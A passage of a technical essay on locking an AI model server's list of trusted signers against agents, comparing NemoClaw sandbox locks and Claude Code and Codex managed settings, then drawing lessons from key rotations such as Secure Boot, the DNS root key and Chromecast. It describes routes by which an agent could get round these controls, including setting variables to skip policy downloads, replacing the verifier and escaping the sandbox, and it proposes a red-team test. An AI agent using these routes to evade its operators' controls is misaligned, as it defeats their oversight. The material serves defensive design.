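NemoClaw also uses Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, to restrict which files the agent can reach. On kernels older than 5.13, it runs without Landlock and gives no warning, though the container's own limits on file access still apply. Continuing without a warning seems inconsistent with the design of the lock, which stops when the evidence is ambiguous.

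The trusted layer can also have flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, covers NVIDIA's security bulletin of 25 August, which announced fixes for 18 vulnerabilities in NemoClaw and OpenShell. Two in OpenShell had a severity score of 9.9 out of 10, and one of those allowed an escape from the sandbox. An agent that escaped might reach the host side, where the locking commands and the stored hashes are. The number of fixes suggests that people are examining this young software closely, but an operator shouldn't assume that the sandbox will contain an agent.

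NVIDIA has since moved some of the supervision off the host. TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) describes a platform announced in September that combines OpenShell with Sentry, a watchdog that runs on separate hardware. An agent that took over the host would still have to defeat the watchdog.

### Settings that administrators manage

To control coding agents, most companies rely on settings that an administrator deploys and the developer's account can't override, rather than running the agents inside NemoClaw. Two widely used agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work this way, and Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes the same pattern for its agent, Cortex Code.

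Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that Claude Code reads a policy from a file in a system directory or from the company's device-management software, and that this policy takes precedence over the developer's own files. The policy can list the permitted tool servers and make Claude Code ignore permission rules from anywhere else. Claude Code reloads the file whenever it changes, so the policy can change at runtime. Directory ownership protects the file, because an agent running as an ordinary user can't write to that directory. A developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit the policy, and so can an agent that can use those rights.

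Companies can also deliver the policy from Anthropic's servers. This is easier to run but weaker, and Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes it as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device that the company doesn't manage, a user can bypass it without administrator rights. Certain variables in the user's command-line environment make Claude Code skip the download, and an agent may well be able to set them for the next session.

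OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two kinds of managed setting in Codex: "managed defaults", which users can change during a session, and "requirements", which they can't override. An administrator can put requirements in a system file, device-management software or OpenAI's cloud. Command rules in the requirements can forbid a command or make Codex ask first, but can't allow one, so a mistaken rule can block work but can't give the agent extra permissions.

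A Codex administrator can also list approved tool servers, and Codex checks each server's name and its command or web address against that list. This would catch the substitution in the Cursor flaw, but not a different program run by the same command, because the list entry holds no hash or signature.

Codex adds a sandbox that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's settings directory is read-only even inside the folder where Codex may write, provided the directory exists when the sandbox applies. This rule would have prevented the Copilot flaw. A user can turn off the whole sandbox with one option, but an administrator can forbid that option through requirements. OpenAI does this for its own staff, according to *Running Codex safely*.

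The products differ most in what they do when a policy doesn't load or a check fails.

| Settings | Who controls them | After a failed load or check |
|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw, unlocked | The agent | The sandbox starts even if the stored hash doesn't match |
| NemoClaw, locked | The operator, from the host | The sandbox refuses to start |
| Claude Code, system file | Administrators of the machine | A file with broken syntax contributes no settings |
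| Claude Code, server-managed | The organisation's owners | By default, the last downloaded copy applies, or none on a first launch |
| Codex, cloud requirements | The organisation's administrators | Codex continues without them if it has no valid saved copy |

Anthropic offers a setting that makes Claude Code exit if it can't download a fresh policy, but this stops all work whenever Anthropic's servers are unreachable. Claude Code already fails closed on some individual settings. For example, if the list of permitted tool servers is invalid as a whole, Claude Code treats it as empty and admits none. Treating an invalid list as empty is also the right default for trusted signers.

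By default, Claude Code takes nearly all of its policy from the highest-ranked source that contains any policy. If a company keeps a strict policy file on every machine and somebody later sets one harmless option on the server, most of the strict file stops applying. The status command lists the skipped source, and a newer option merges the sources instead.

### The legitimate work that a lock blocks

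Agents have good reasons to change their own files. While NemoClaw's lock is up, an agent can't install a skill, schedule a job or write to its saved memory, and the operator can't switch to another AI model without first lowering the lock. NVIDIA had to leave the session record directories writable because the agent's interface creates files there. According to NVIDIA's documentation, operators had to rebuild an OpenClaw sandbox to change its model in May, but by July they could lower the lock temporarily instead. This is more convenient, but it probably also means that operators lower the lock more often.

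Codex has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its sandbox makes the project's version-control records read-only, which stops an agent from tampering with them but also from making a commit without leaving the sandbox. Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, gives each session access to the user's folders through permission rules it supplies at launch. If a company accepts only the rules in its managed policy, Claude Code drops Cowork's rules, and Claude can't save files until an administrator adds the folders to the policy.

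Locking a signer list should cause much less trouble, because agents have hardly any reason to edit one. NemoClaw locks skills and plugins because any of them could carry hostile code. If the signer list were locked and the loader checked signatures, the skill and plugin directories could stay writable, since a skill without an approved signature wouldn't load. The agent couldn't use skills it had written itself until somebody reviewed and signed them, but that seems a reasonable restriction for an agent that handles sensitive data.

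### The separation a lock needs, and a test of it

The flaws and limits above point to four conditions for protecting a signer list from an agent on the same machine. The list must be owned by root or another account that the agent can't use. The verifier must run under a different account from the agent. The command that unlocks the list must work only from outside the agent's sandbox, and the hashes for checking the list must also be stored outside it. Copilot failed the first condition, and NemoClaw's shared-account arrangement fails the second. A setup that lets the agent run commands as root without a password fails all four, unless the agent has root only inside a sandbox it can't escape.

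Where the conditions are met, the agent would need a flaw in the kernel, the sandbox or the verifier to get around the lock. The sceptics' claim that it will simply do so is therefore too strong. But the August bulletin shows that such flaws exist, so an operator with a lot to lose has good reason to put the verifier on a separate machine.

An operator can test a particular installation by signing a harmless model with an unapproved key, K2, and telling an agent to get that model loaded by any means. The test agent should have the same account, tools and network access as the deployed agent. The lock fails if the server ever loads the model. Even if the agent is denied permission to edit the list, it might replace the verifier, change the path to the list, or prepare a file that takes effect at the next restart. The test should therefore include a restart and a period when an operator has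 lowered the lock. The operator should also run the test once with the list unlocked. If the agent fails even then, its failure against the lock is only weak evidence that the lock works.

NVIDIA already requires a narrow version of this, in which image tests confirm before release that the agent's account can't run the locking tools. Codex has a command that runs any program inside its sandbox, which makes small trials easy. Neither replaces letting a capable agent search for a way around the lock that the designers didn't think of.

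A single success shows that an agent can break the lock, but failed attempts only limit how likely a success is. If each attempt has a probability p of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 failures would suggest a success rate below about 1% per attempt. Attempts by one model aren't independent, because it tends to try the same ideas, and a stronger model may find a route that the first one missed. The operator would have to repeat the test for each new model and each major update to the sandbox.

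## What happens when a locked trust root has to change

Supporters of a startup lock and supporters of replaceable roots disagree about whether a lock makes trusted keys too hard to replace. Every key has to change eventually, and if a fixed list makes the change slow or risky, the resulting outages could do more harm than the attacks the lock prevents. The best evidence comes from outside AI. In 2026, Microsoft replaced the certificates behind Secure Boot, and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, replaced the key at the top of the DNS. In 2025, an expired certificate disabled many of Google's Chromecasts. Browser makers had already abandoned a scheme that let websites restrict which keys browsers would accept for them.

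### Secure Boot's 2011 certificates

On most PCs, Secure Boot, the startup check affected by PKfail, has relied on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. The certificate that authorises changes to Secure Boot's lists and the one for other companies' boot programs expired in June 2026, and the one for Windows' own boot program expired in October 2026 (itelio, 2025, reposting a Microsoft notice). The expiries affected most supported Windows systems released since 2012, including virtual machines, but not the Copilot+ PCs of 2025.

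Microsoft could add its 2023 certificates to existing machines because most PCs accept a Microsoft key exchange key. The holder of that key can update the lists of accepted and rejected signers, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. Microsoft signed an update, and Windows passed it to the firmware. Adding a new key exchange key requires a signature made with the platform key, which usually belongs to the manufacturer, so Microsoft needed the manufacturers' help with that step. Each PC also had to receive the 2023 certificate before any boot program signed under it, or the PC would not start.

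Most home users and businesses got the new certificates through monthly Windows updates, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* advised organisations to plan the change for servers and specialised devices. Microsoft released the update in stages, each month adding more devices that it rated "High Confidence", and gave administrators a script to check which machines had the new certificates.

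Some PCs had firmware that couldn't accept or keep the new certificates until the manufacturer updated it. Notebookcheck warned that Windows might attempt the change on such a PC and leave it in what Microsoft calls a degraded state. Other machines would never get the new certificates. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* lists unsupported systems among them, including Windows 10 machines without paid extended updates.

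These machines still work. PC firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a boot program, partly because it can't rely on the machine's clock. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (February 2026) said that a device without the new certificates would start and operate normally. But Microsoft stops signing with the old keys once their certificates expire, so a machine that trusts only those keys can't install newer boot programs or new entries in its list of rejected files.

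Expiry doesn't withdraw trust either. If Microsoft signed a flawed boot program in 2015, an attacker can still install it on such a machine in 2027, and it will pass the check. Adding the program to the list of rejected files would block it, but the machine can no longer receive updates to that list. A failed update causes few outages, so the owner sees nothing wrong and nobody has a reason to repair it.

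### The new DNS root key

The DNS change was riskier, because a resolver that lacks the new root key rejects genuine answers. At 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026, as planned, KSK-2024 replaced KSK-2017 as the signer of the root's key set. It was the second such change since the root was first signed in 2010.

The work had started more than two years earlier. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explain that the original plan was to change the key every three years. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies where staff use the key. A replacement generated in 2023 then had to be retired because the hardware modules protecting it were no longer supported. Guarding a key in hardware can therefore delay its replacement, and KSK-2017 signed the root for eight years.

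ICANN published KSK-2024 in the root on 11 January 2025, 21 months before it replaced the previous key. Resolvers that follow RFC 5011, the automatic procedure with the 30-day wait, began trusting it on about 10 February, when the share of resolvers reporting the new key rose sharply. By July 2026 that share was above 95%. Resolvers were much slower to delete old keys. About 3.5% of those reporting still held the original 2010 key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

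The 95% figure comes from signals in which some resolvers tell the root servers which keys they trust. It leaves out resolvers that send no signal, and it counts a resolver serving one household the same as one serving a city. The signals can also be wrong. In 2017, some resolvers reported keys that had never been used for the root, and others seemed to alternate between the old key and the new one, perhaps because several shared an address. ICANN postponed the first change by a year to investigate.

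This time, the disruption seems to have been small. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's 15 October statement that the change was complete and that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no complaints on a DNS operators' mailing list two days after the change, but it did find an administrator who described undelivered e-mail on Zimbra mail servers running older versions of Ubuntu Linux.

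*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) gives a careful account of one failure. Niiranen's year-old ASUS router had the latest official firmware, dated 31 August 2026, but trusted only the old root key. The day after the root key changed, Reddit's main page loaded but its images didn't, because they come from separate addresses that the router could no longer verify. The fault looked random because DNS answers saved before the change can keep some sites working for a while. The router's DNS software relies on the manufacturer to supply new root keys. ASUS hadn't supplied the new one, although a volunteer project that makes alternative firmware for ASUS routers had added it in February. The account covers one router with DNSSEC checking switched on, so it doesn't show how common the fault was.

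Another possible reason a resolver lacks the new key is that its software doesn't have permission to write to the directory where it stores keys. Wessels and Arends tell administrators whose resolvers lack the key to check for this. Such a resolver can detect the new key and wait out the 30 days but can't save it. An operator who made the list read-only for security, and then relied on the automatic procedure to update it, would have caused their own outage.

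Low complaint counts are also weak evidence that a change did little harm. After the 2018 change, ICANN had heard of only two internet providers with outages, but APNIC Labs (2018) thought the claim of little harm was worth checking and compared it with its own measurements. ICANN was also prepared to reverse the 2018 change if harm reached an agreed level. The next root key change, with a new key due in 2027, will also replace the signature algorithm. Some commenters in ICANN's *Proposed Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) objected that the plan has no defined criteria for adjusting the schedule.

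### The Chromecast outage

On 9 March 2025, at 16:44 UTC, a certificate that Google had issued for its second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio expired after ten years (Thomson, 2025). These devices play video and sound sent from a phone. The phone's app first checks a chain of certificates to confirm that Google made the device, and the expired certificate was in the middle of that chain. Users saw a message that the device was untrusted, possibly because of outdated firmware. The apps rejected the devices only because the certificate had expired, since nobody had stolen a key or changed the device.

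Many owners tried a factory reset, though Google asked them not to. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* (2025) reports that the fault blocked setup as well as casting, and that a device had to be online to receive the fix. A reset Chromecast has lost its Wi-Fi details, so it probably couldn't get online without passing the check that the fix was meant to repair. Google released the fix over several days and promised separate instructions for owners who had already reset their devices. The number of affected devices is unknown, and the sales figures posted by users on Google's support forum aren't reliable.

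Google could have prevented the outage by issuing a new certificate a year earlier, when every connected device could still have received it normally. *Addressing the Chromecast Certificate Expiration* (McAllister, 2025) describes Google's approach as standard among makers of consumer devices, who often issue one long-lived certificate and never replace it. McAllister works for DigiCert, which sells certificates, but the Chromecast case fits this pattern.

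### Browser key pinning

HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), standardised in 2015, was meant to stop attackers from impersonating a website with a false certificate issued by an authority that browsers trusted. On a browser's first visit, the site sent hashes of its keys and a time limit. Until the limit passed, the browser refused any connection to the site that didn't use one of those keys.

If a site pins its keys for a year and loses them after a month, it can get a valid new certificate the same day and serve new visitors, but people who visited just before the loss can't get in for almost a year. The site can't tell their browsers to forget the pins, because a browser accepts new instructions only over a connection that matches the old pins. The standard required each site to pin a spare key, which helped only if the site kept the spare safe and separate. In 2016, the web design magazine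 *Smashing Magazine* locked out some of its readers when it changed certificates while their browsers still held year-long pins. An intruder who briefly controlled a site could also pin their own key and leave the owner unable to serve returning visitors.

Google announced in October 2017 that Chrome would drop HPKP, citing low use and the risk of lockouts. Firefox later dropped it too. Google recommended Certificate Transparency instead, so browser makers in effect replaced a lock with a public record of changes. HPKP's removal counts against locks whose owner can't reach the machines that hold them. Signal's pinned root has lasted better, probably because Signal can replace it by updating its own app.

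### Three causes of failure

These cases have three different causes, although people often cite them together as proof that fixed trust roots are dangerous. In the first, nobody can change the key. In the second, a certificate expires. In the third, a replacement exists but never reaches the machine. The table also includes the MSI computers, whose leaked keys are fixed in fuses.

| Case | Could the owner change the trusted key? | Did a certificate expire? | Did a replacement arrive? | What happened |
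|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSI computers | No | No | None was possible | They still trust the leaked key |
| Website with lost HPKP keys | Not until the time limit passed | No | The site had no way to send one | Returning visitors couldn't connect |
| Chromecast | Yes | Yes, and apps enforced the date | Only after the outage began | Apps rejected genuine devices |
| PC without the 2023 certificates | Yes, if its firmware allowed it | Yes, but firmware ignored the date | No | It starts but misses boot security fixes |
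| Niiranen's router | Yes | No | Not in time | It rejected genuine DNS answers |

A list locked only until restart avoids the first cause. The operator of the model server can replace K1 with K3 in the stored list, and every server will use K3 after its next restart. The MSI and HPKP cases are strong arguments against permanent locks and locks on other people's machines, but they provide little evidence about a startup lock on servers that the operator controls.

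Locking the list doesn't stop its certificates from expiring, and it makes the problem slightly harder to fix. If the list contains certificates and the verifier enforces their dates, a server that starts on 1 June with a certificate expiring on 20 June will pass every startup check, then reject all new models from the 20th. Every server with that certificate will start rejecting models at the same moment, even if the operator staggers restarts. Models already in memory keep running, so the operator might not notice until traffic rises and new copies fail to load their weights. At startup, the server should therefore raise an alarm about any certificate that will expire before the server's next planned restart. An operator can avoid the problem by listing bare keys, which have no dates, but then a forgotten key stays trusted until somebody removes it.

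Updates can still arrive late or not at all, and the lock adds a step that can fail. After a new list reaches the disk, the server has to restart to read it. A server that nobody has restarted for months may still have an old list in memory even though the correct one is on disk. An inventory tool that reads only the disk would report that server as ready.

Old server images carry the same risk. Digital Matters' *The Root KSK Rollover Is Done* (2026) advises administrators to recheck the DNS root key whenever they restore an old server image or bring a spare appliance into service. A cluster that starts model servers from a stored image does this many times a day, so one outdated image could keep putting the old list on new servers long after the operator thinks the change is finished.

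### What a fleet operator can do

An AI company that runs its own servers has a full inventory of them, can read the list of trusted signers each one is using, and can decide when each one restarts. If 95% of a fleet of 10,000 servers has adopted a new key, the company can identify the other 500 by name. Google couldn't switch on an unplugged Chromecast, and ICANN couldn't restart an internet provider's resolver. ICANN also had to estimate what share of resolvers had adopted its new key, using optional signals from the resolvers.

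A planned change from K1 to K3 could go like this:

1. The supplier announces K3 well ahead and continues to sign with K1.
2. The operator confirms K3 through a second channel, such as a call to a known contact, and puts {K1, K3} in the stored list and in every image.
3. Servers pick up the new list at their normal restarts.
4. The operator compares the list in each server's memory with the intended one, and has every server verify a small test file signed with K3.
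5. When every server has passed, the supplier starts signing with K3 and re-signs any older models still in use.
6. The operator removes K1 from the stored list and the images, and checks after the next restarts that no server still trusts it.

The fourth step gives the operator evidence from every server before anything depends on K3. Neither ICANN nor Google could get such evidence. A long notice period is a poor substitute for this check, since Niiranen's router missed the DNS change despite 21 months' notice. If K3 is faulty, the supplier can go back to K1 at once, because every server still accepts it. The last step deserves as much care as the others, because many resolvers kept the 2010 root key for years after its revocation.

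The operator can also repair a server that has rejected everything by starting it from a known image over a separate management network. A Chromecast owner could only wait for an update over a connection that the failed check might block. The management network must not depend on the key that is changing.

These advantages disappear when an AI company sends its software or servers to customers. A hospital that runs its own model server may refuse restarts for months or keep the machine off the internet, which leaves the supplier with much the same difficulty as ASUS. The supplier can still use a startup lock, but it should ship the next key alongside the current one from the beginning. Emergencies are harder for everyone. If K1 leaks, the operator can't spend weeks on overlapping keys, so the lock requires a full round of restarts that an unlocked list would avoid.

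### Measuring the cost

None of these cases compares locked and unlocked servers during the same key change, so none of them measures what a startup lock adds. An operator could run that comparison. It would assign servers at random to a locked or an unlocked list, replace a test key on all of them, and record four numbers for each group:

- the time until the last server trusts the new key, and until the last one drops the old key;
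- the number of restarts made only for the change;
- the number of genuine models that servers reject because their list is out of date;
- the hours of lost capacity, including the time staff take to find the cause.

The count should cover every server in the inventory, including those that don't report. The operator should also repeat the test as an unannounced emergency, because a planned change can share restarts with other updates and may add almost no disruption.

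Suppose the list changes n times a year. Let c be the average cost of the extra restarts for each change, f the added chance that the lock turns a change into an outage, and H the cost of that outage. Let q be the amount by which the lock lowers the yearly chance of a successful substitution attack, and D the damage from one. The lock is worth having if

qD > n(c + fH)

If the trust root changes twice a year without extra restarts, and the lock adds a 1% chance of a $200,000 outage to each change, the lock's expected cost is $4,000 a year. If a substitution attack would cost $10 million, the lock pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than 0.04 percentage points. If each change also required emergency restarts costing $500,000 in total, the lock's expected cost would rise to about $1 million a year, and it would have to lower that chance by about ten percentage points.

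These figures are invented, but they show that the result depends mostly on whether changes can wait for restarts that would happen anyway. An operator can measure n, c, f and H within a year of drills. Incident reports are little help in estimating q, so operators who adopt the lock should record every rejected attempt to change the list and work out which came from attackers and which from their own staff.
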